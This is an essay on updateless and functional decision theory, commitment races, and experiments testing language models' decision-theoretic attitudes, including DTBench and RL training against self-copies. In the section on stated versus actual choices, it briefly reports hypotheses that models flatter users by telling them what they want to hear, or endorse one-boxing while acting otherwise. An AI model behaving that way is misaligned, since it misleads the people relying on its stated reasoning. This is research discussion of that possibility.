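Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, thinks FDT gives bad advice in much less exotic cases. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* gives the example of someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and will never meet another blackmailer. Schwarz calls it "insane" not to pay, but concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. The remaining argument for FDT is that its agents end up better off, which Schwarz doubts is true in general.

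Newcomb's Revenge is the clearest counterexample. The agent again faces a transparent box with $1,000 and an opaque box, but this time the demon has predicted what the agent would do in the *original* Newcomb's problem, and has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicted two-boxing. Everyone sensibly takes both boxes. Schwarz points out that committed one-boxers then get $1,000 and committed two-boxers get $1,001,000.

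Suppose an agent is equally likely to meet Newcomb's demon, which rewards predicted one-boxers, or an opposite demon, which rewards predicted two-boxers, and that neither demon ever errs. One-boxers average ($1,000,000 + $1,000)/2 = $500,500, and two-boxers average ($1,000 + $1,001,000)/2 = $501,000. One-boxers do better only if Newcomb's demon is at least slightly more likely than its opposite.

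The usual reply, which *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* gives to similar cases, is that such problems are unfair, since one can describe a world that punishes the followers of any decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does in that problem. Newcomb's Revenge is unfair by this definition because it pays people for what they would do in a different problem. MacAskill answers that Yudkowsky and Soares admit they cannot define the class of fair problems exactly, and that they do not explain why success within it should matter so much. AI designers have particular reason to ask why it should, because an AI system will meet whatever problems the world contains, fair or not.

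A reader of Schwarz's blog gives an answer about frequency that seems to merit more weight: people constantly decide whom to trust by judging character, and hardly anyone rewards others for being untrustworthy. Schwarz replies that real people also care about integrity, reputation and one another, and that far fewer situations resemble Newcomb's problem once their utilities include these things.

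Schwarz would instead build a CDT agent that cares what happens to others and has a vengeful streak. In Soares and Fallenstein's ordinary blackmail case, this agent refuses to pay if it values its pride at more than the $50 million it would save by paying, so a blackmailer who can predict this won't threaten it. The agent would still take both boxes in the transparent Newcomb problem, but Schwarz thinks that situation practically never arises. That claim is more doubtful for AI systems, because other agents may be able to inspect their code.

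Newcomb's Revenge is a weaker objection to UDT than to a fixed habit of one-boxing. A UDT agent that gave the two demons equal prior probability would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that policy has the higher average payoff. But this means nobody can tell what UDT recommends in Newcomb's problem without knowing what else the agent's prior contains.

### Advice, commitment and design

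MacAskill proposes assessing acts and agents separately, each by its causal consequences. Defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can then be the right act even though a cooperator is the right sort of person to be. On this view, updateless theories and CDT are answers to different questions, and the Bomb case shows only that a good disposition can lead to a terrible act.

A defender of FDT can accept much of this by presenting the theory as an account of commitment, in which the agent resolves, once and for all, to do whatever it would have wanted to bind itself to do. The defender then gets FDT's recommendations, including the one in Bomb, without having to claim that burning to death is rational at the time. But a CDT agent would make the same exception as Son-of-CDT, so its resolution would not cover Bomb's predictor if she made her forecast before the agent made the resolution.

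Demski, who rejects the separation of acts from policies, distinguishes an adviser, who finds an agent in some situation with certain beliefs and tells it what to do, from a designer, who puts a decision procedure into a problem and sees how it fares. For the designer, a problem is a process that may consult the procedure several times, perhaps once when the predictor asks how it would respond to a full box and again when the agent actually chooses. In a comment on MacAskill's critique, Demski argues that nobody should pose a decision problem without saying how agents get into it. The description of Bomb includes this, and agents who take Left do better under the odds it gives.

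Thinking like a designer also exposes faulty decision problems. In the Smoking Lesion, a genetic defect causes both cancer and a liking for smoking. Smoking itself is harmless, but smokers get cancer more often. If everyone follows CDT and prefers to smoke, however, everyone smokes whether or not they have the defect, so smoking cannot be correlated with cancer. Demski thinks it is unfair to give an agent false beliefs about agents like itself and then blame its decision theory for the result.

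Demski therefore asks that problems be calibrated, meaning that the agent's beliefs match what the process produces. There are two ways to make this precise. Under *observation calibration*, an agent that sees a full box must have beliefs that fit the cases where the box really is full. The predictor may still consider, when the box is empty, how the agent would respond to a full one. *Subjective-state calibration* counts every occasion on which the agent has those beliefs, including those the predictor only imagines. An agent that seems to see a full box must then allow that it may exist only in the predictor's imagination.

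The transparent-box problem meets the first condition without changes, and UDT has the best average result on any problem that meets it. The second condition suits agents that update, because it makes them doubt whether they are real, and a CDT agent needs that doubt to find the best policy. Demski leans towards the first as more general, but acknowledges that the two may be equally expressive.

None of this refutes the adviser, who can agree that Bomb is perfectly calibrated and still tell the agent to take Right. Someone building an AI system has better reason to care about average results. But UDT is optimal only relative to a prior, which Demski counts as a real drawback. CDT and EDT can work from the agent's current beliefs, whereas UDT also needs this prior, and the problem does not supply one.

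### What may the prior know?

In counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, provided that the agent would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, an updateful agent keeps its $10 because paying would gain it nothing. A UDT agent pays because, before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45.

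A UDT agent responds to new information whenever doing so is best according to its prior. MacAskill suggests that FDT would have someone whose prior favoured avocado sandwiches order avocado even after finding that they prefer hummus. Demski replies that the best policy by the prior is to order whichever one turns out to taste better.

If the predictor uses the trillionth binary digit of pi instead of a coin, and the agent has never computed that digit, the value of paying depends on the prior. If the prior assigns equal probability to both values of the digit, paying is still worth $45. If the prior includes the digit, and it is the one on which the predictor asks for money, paying is worth −$10, because the digit, unlike the coin flip, could not have been different. A textbook prior would settle the matter by assigning probability 1 to every mathematical truth, but no real agent can compute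 them all. The designer must therefore decide how much mathematics to include in the prior, and the agent's behaviour depends on that decision.

Knowing the digit might be useful elsewhere, but an agent that lets it affect this decision will refuse to pay, and so gives up the $45 that a policy of paying was worth before the agent knew the digit. More generally, letting a decision depend on a fact helps the agent fit its action to the world, but also lets others exploit that dependence. An agent that learns everything and then chooses which facts to use is still either updating or updateless. It has already updated if that choice depends on what it has learned; otherwise, it fixed its policy in advance and is updateless.

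*A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (Demski, 2024) illustrates a problem with fixing the prior. In its example, the predictor returns every week, forever, to ask for more money based on the same coin toss. According to the prior, each payment is as good a deal as the first, so UDT never stops paying. Demski expects many readers to feel foolish by the hundredth week, and more so if a digit of pi replaces the coin.

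Demski then supposes that the agent's prior gave a 50% chance to living in Lizard World, where lizards richly reward anyone whose policy on Earth is to behave updatefully. The agent lives on Earth and has never seen a lizard, but if it follows UDT, it will still refuse the mugging if the lizards' reward is large enough. Even at a probability of one in a million, a reward of about $45 million outweighs the $45 that the mugging is worth. An agent needs a broad prior to learn what kind of world it is in, and a broad prior gives some weight to very strange worlds. Saying that UDT pays in counterfactual mugging assumes that none of these worlds changes the result.

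One remedy is to require the agent to eventually update on every fact. It would then stop paying the weekly visitor, but it would again have a motive to commit itself in advance. The tiling theorems do not help choose a prior because they take the agent's prior as given.

Another remedy is to let the agent update on its own calculations but not on its observations. That gives up the $45 in the pi case, which may be a small loss if such cases are rare. The loss is greater when the agent faces a rival, because working out what a rival will do is also a calculation.

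### Two agents that refuse to yield

In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and each can yield or hold course. The payoffs, which follow Macé, Clifton and Kollin in *Open-minded updatelessness*, are 0 for holding course while the other driver yields, −1 for yielding to a driver who holds course, and −10 for a crash. Each driver thinks the other is either responsive, meaning it predicts its opponent's policy and yields if the opponent won't, or stubborn, meaning it never yields.

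Let p be an updateless driver's prior probability that the other driver is stubborn. A policy of never yielding has an expected value of −10p, because it leads to a crash only against a stubborn driver. A policy of yielding to anyone who holds course has an expected value of −1, because both types of driver then hold course. Never yielding is better whenever p is below 1/10.

Suppose p is 0.05 under the first driver's prior and 0.02 under the second's. The first expects −0.5 from never yielding and the second expects −0.2, so both adopt that policy. They crash and get −10 each, when either could have yielded and lost 1. Seeing the other car hold course doesn't change either driver's policy, because each took that possibility into account when choosing it.

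If the first driver had worked out the second's policy before choosing its own, it would have yielded. But a driver known to yield to committed opponents gives every opponent a reason to commit. Each driver therefore does better to commit before learning what the other will do. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes this as a trap for agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care, for example, whether an opponent's malice produced their options. Kokotajlo also warns that building a highly capable AI and letting it modify itself may be such a situation. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives the example of two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource.

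Yudkowsky expects capable agents to avoid racing to commit first, because it helps only against opponents who give in to commitments. Suppose two players must agree on how to split $10 or get nothing, and one demands $6 while the other thinks $5 is fair. Yudkowsky would have the second player accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The first player then gets slightly less than $5 on average, so committing early to the demand gains nothing.

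Accepting unfair demands only some of the time works against an opponent who responds to incentives and shares one's idea of a fair split. But if two players are dividing $10 and each sincerely thinks $6 is its own fair share, each will accept the other's demand for $6 with a probability just below 4/6, because it regards the other as entitled to only $4. More than a third of their negotiations then end with nothing for either. Yudkowsky concedes that this is a property the solution should have, and that he cannot derive it from first principles. Dai, who has thought about the problem since 2009, is less sure that a good solution exists.

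*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* disputes that agents must rush to commit. On its account, an agent only has to commit before it learns the others' commitments by simulating them, and before its own deliberations grow too large for others to simulate, and both deadlines leave plenty of time to think. But more time does not determine which demand the agent should commit to, and two agents that think at length from different priors can still settle on incompatible demands.

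### Letting the prior change

Another weakness is that an agent may commit before it has thought of a relevant possibility. Macé and colleagues address this with *open-minded updatelessness*. When such an agent thinks of a new possibility, it revises its prior to the one it should have had at the start, had it known of that possibility. It then follows the policy that looks best under the revised prior, among those consistent with what it has already done.

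In one version of chicken, a driver named Alice has never considered that anyone might be stubborn. She plans to hold course, and is surprised when the other driver also holds course. It then occurs to her that the other driver might be stubborn. If her revised prior gives stubborn drivers a probability above 1/10, she yields, which is the right policy by that prior. But a responsive driver can foresee this, and will hold course to make her consider that possibility. Alice then gets −1 against an opponent who would have yielded to a more closed-minded driver.

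Macé and colleagues show that an agent cannot always both follow the best policy according to its revised prior and be safe from this kind of exploitation. They prefer following the best policy, and accept that Alice will sometimes lose out. They leave open how she should set her priors and how to treat mathematical facts she has not yet worked out. Open-mindedness would not have helped the two drivers who crashed, since both had considered stubborn opponents from the start but judged them unlikely.

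Demski reaches a similar position by asking what prior designers should give an AI if they already knew exactly what humans value. An AI with a very broad prior would make sacrifices for worlds that nobody believes in. The natural choice is humans' own prior, but people do not know what that is. If the designers had narrowed it down to two candidates, they would want the AI to find out which was right and use it rather than hedge between them forever. So the AI should update about which prior to use while remaining updateless about other things. Demski suspects that some condition separates the two kinds of question, but has not found it.

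More recently, Demski has suggested making the prior part of the agent's state of mind, alongside its current beliefs. The agent would use both in each decision and could revise the prior as it acquired new concepts. Demski wants this partly for cases where an AI and the humans who must trust it do not share the same concepts. But the proposal includes no rule for when to revise the prior. Without one, a rival who can influence the revisions can do to the agent what the responsive driver did to Alice.

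## Simulations and tests on language models

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, tested the case for leaving the $1,000 by simulating agents that face transparent boxes under rule A. The population had 3,000 agents, half following CDT and half FDT. In each generation, every agent played 100 rounds against a predictor that was right 99% of the time. Box A held 1,000 points, and box B held 10,000 or nothing. The program then copied 1% of the agents, with high scorers more likely to be copied, and removed 1%, with low scorers more likely to be removed. It also gave 0.1% a random new type. FDT agents took over within 100 generations. They had also taken over after 200 generations in a population that began with only CDT agents, where random type changes produced the first FDT agents.

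The outcome follows from the set-up. With these rewards, an FDT agent averages 9,910 points a round and a CDT agent 1,100, so a program that copies high scorers will breed FDT agents. In general, if the boxes hold H and L points and the predictor's accuracy is p, leaving L behind has the higher average whenever p is above H/(2H − L), which is about 53% for Topper's rewards. Below that accuracy, an FDT agent takes both boxes, as a CDT agent does, so on average it never scores lower than a CDT agent. Topper also ran six simulations with random rewards and accuracies, and FDT quickly took over in three of them. This is also unsurprising, because about 61% of such random draws put p above the threshold.

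The simulation concerns updatelessness, since its agents choose after seeing the money. But a program that always left the 1,000 when the other box was full would have scored just as well as FDT in the main run. Topper's selection rule also amounts to Greene's second experiment, which varies the agent's decision theory, and two-boxers can accept its result.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built an agent that compares policies directly. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory for agents whose hypotheses may all be wrong in some respect. The agent can hold several models of the world without assigning probabilities to them, and picks the policy with the best worst-case outcome.

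Their version of Newcomb's problem has a transparent box with $1 and an opaque one with $10 or nothing. The agent chooses a probability p of one-boxing. A predictor of accuracy α reads this policy and forecasts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The agent's average winnings are then

10 × [p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p) = 11 − 10α + p(20α − 11).

The last term is positive when the accuracy α is above 0.55, so the agent should always one-box above that value and never below it. It did so in simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes.

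This experiment tests only one-boxing with an opaque box, where an EDT agent does equally well. The agent also had nothing to learn, because Aryal and colleagues gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. The agent's update rule is more relevant. Ordinary updating discards the value of whatever an observation rules out, whereas the infra-Bayesian rule keeps that value as a constant, so a plan that looked best before the observation still looks best after it. An agent that sees a full box needs something like this to leave the thousand. But the agent in the Newcomb experiment sees nothing informative before it chooses, so the experiment doesn't test this rule.

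### What DTBench can tell apart

Developers don't program a decision theory into a language model, so researchers have to test which one, if any, its answers fit. The main benchmark for this is DTBench, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes it as 537 handcrafted multiple-choice questions on Newcomb-like problems, most of them written by the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld. Of these, 407 have correct answers and test capability, such as working out what a given theory recommends. The other 130 test attitudes, such as whether the model itself would recommend one-boxing.

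Random guessing scores 40% on the capability questions. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 98%, so these questions now barely distinguish the best models. The results do not include models released after 10 August 2026.

In DTBench's results, models that did better on the capability questions tended to favour CDT less on the attitude questions. The correlation is about 0.8 across all the models examined, 0.55 among OpenAI's models and 0.97 among Anthropic's, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. Among models that understood a scenario equally well, those with higher overall capability scores still leaned further towards EDT, so the trend doesn't seem to come from all models sharing one leaning that the stronger ones apply more accurately.

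Among Anthropic's flagship models, attitudes toward CDT correlate as strongly with release date as with reasoning ability. Better reasoning could lead models to reject CDT, but so could anything else that changed steadily from one model to the next. One candidate is training text from LessWrong, the forum where much of the work on UDT first appeared and where one-boxing is very popular. The developers say the cause is unclear.

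A more basic limitation is that the trend does not show whether models are moving towards updatelessness. DTBench scores an attitude answer as agreeing with EDT, with CDT, with both or with neither. When the box is opaque, or a copy's move is hidden, EDT usually gives the same answer as FDT and UDT, so a model that moves away from CDT could be moving towards any of the three. Making the money visible would separate EDT from the other two, because an EDT agent that sees the million also takes the thousand. In a comment on *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, an account of a 2026 training experiment, a member of the DTBench team wrote that they want to add updatelessness to the benchmark but that it is not currently a priority.

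### Stated theories and actual choices

The same experimenters also asked models for their favourite decision theory. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT in all 100 answers, though Fable 5 often added that it meant the broader family of theories associated with LessWrong. An agent that actually followed FDT would leave the thousand even when it could see that the other box was full.

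There are several reasons not to expect that from the answers alone. One commenter suspects that models tell users what they want to hear, since people who bring up FDT are usually its fans. The experimenters' question didn't mention FDT, which weakens this explanation, but asking for "the correct decision theory" may itself hint at who is asking. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* raises the possibility that a model facing an unreliable predictor gains by praising one-boxing and then taking both boxes. Answers also shift with the wording. In an informal test, a Claude Fable model took both boxes when asked in the usual way and only one when told to ignore the consensus among philosophers.

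Whether a model's preferences guide its behaviour is an open question in many areas besides decision theory. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* that researchers in earlier studies typically told models how to act, which makes it hard to tell whether the models were acting on preferences or following instructions.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a prisoner's dilemma and told each one how similar it was to the other player, on a scale from 0% to 100%. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six of the nine always defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in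 70% of its answers at 80% similarity, but its cooperation rate fell back to zero as similarity rose further.

Most of these models therefore act on their resemblance to another player, at least in a game described in a prompt. But they may not reason about it carefully, since three of them cooperated even when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Because the other player's move is hidden, the results also cannot distinguish an updateless model from one that follows EDT. *Solving Newcomb's Paradox in Real Life*, in which the author played the predictor and a language model chose, has the same limitation because it used the original problem rather than the transparent one.

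### Training against copies

Whatever a model's present leanings, further training can change them. The Kimi experimenters took Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model, and trained it by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat answers that score well. It played prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Mutual cooperation paid each player 1 point and mutual defection 0, while a lone defector got 2 and the player it exploited lost 1. (Some versions offered the lone defector 10.)

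For each of 32 prompts, the program sampled 16 answers and scored each by its average result against the other 15. It then reinforced answers that scored above the group's average and discouraged those below it. Suppose k of the 16 cooperate. A defector meets k cooperators and totals 2k points. A cooperator meets k − 1 other cooperators and 16 − k defectors, for a total of (k − 1) − (16 − k) = 2k − 17. A defector therefore scores 17 points more than a cooperator whatever k is, so every mixed group pushes the model towards defection. If all 16 act alike, they score the same and the group doesn't change the model.

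The model ends up worse off, since each member of a population of defectors gets 0, while each would get 1 if they all cooperated. The training method doesn't account for this because it compares answers while holding the rest of the group fixed, much as a CDT agent holds its copy's choice fixed. One commenter extends the reasoning to Newcomb's problem. If the probability that the predictor fills the box equals the model's probability of one-boxing, all the answers in a group have the same chance of finding it full, and those that take both boxes score higher on average.

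That training produces defection is no surprise. Bell and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in environments which respond to an agent's policy, a broad class of reinforcement learners can converge only on policies characteristic of CDT. Aryal and colleagues take this as a reason to build agents that evaluate whole policies. What the Kimi experiment adds is that the change spread to the model's stated views:

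- In 1,000 samples, Kimi became 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory.
- On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from EDT to CDT and 2 moved back. The net change amounts to about 32% of the questions on which Kimi had sided with EDT alone.

Only 3 of the 24 answers concerned prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Another 7 involved predictors, and 3 were abstract. Kimi still answered just under 90% of the capability questions correctly, so it had not simply lost its understanding of the subject.

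The experimenters chose a very simple environment so that the effect would be easy to find, and they have no good estimate of its size in commercial training. They think it very unlikely that companies train models on anything so similar to a twin prisoner's dilemma. In more varied tasks the pressure towards CDT may be weaker, although the amount of training may be far larger, and a developer might easily override the effect by training for the attitudes it wants. Rewarding a team of copies for their joint result would also remove their incentive to exploit one another. The trend among released models is away from CDT, which one of DTBench's developers takes as a sign that companies are not yet doing much training of the relevant kind.

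This experiment doesn't test updatelessness either, because the copy's move stays hidden. But it matters for the proposal to build updateless agents, because the same kind of training would presumably discourage agents from leaving visible money behind. Every answer in a group would respond to the same full box, and the answers that took both boxes would score $1,000 more than the rest.

### What a test with visible money would need

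Searches found no test of language models on transparent boxes or Parfit's hitchhiker. Such a test looks feasible, because an experimenter can run the same model many times. A commenter on *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* points out that anyone who can run the model can estimate how often it would pay the driver in the hitchhiker problem. An experimenter could play the predictor under rule A by sampling the model's response to a full box and filling the real box accordingly. The reward would have to be something the model can use in a task, such as computing time, because offering a hypothetical million would mostly test the model's stated choices.

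The test should record the model's responses to an empty box and a full one, under both rule A and rule B. The best policy depends on the rule, but a model that has merely learned a habit of one-boxing would follow the same policy under both.

Changing the amounts would help too. With $1,500 in box B and $1,000 in box A, the formula from Topper's simulation puts the threshold under rule A at 1,500/2,000, or 75%. A model that evaluates policies by their average payoff should take only box B when the predictor's accuracy is above that threshold and both boxes when it is below. CDT and EDT agents that are sure the full box is real would take both at any accuracy. Unfamiliar amounts would also make it harder for a model to recite a known answer. Disguising the story may not be enough, because Kimi reliably recognised the prisoner's dilemma even in prompts that avoided its usual vocabulary.

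In the hitchhiker version, a model trained to be honest may pay because it promised to, so the driver should predict whether the model will pay, without asking for a promise.

When a model leaves the thousand, the hardest alternative explanation to rule out is that it follows CDT but suspects it is being run as part of the prediction. That suspicion is reasonable if the experimenter predicts the model's choice by running it on the same prompt. The experimenter could instead predict from the model's answers to other questions, but would then have to show that those predictions are accurate.
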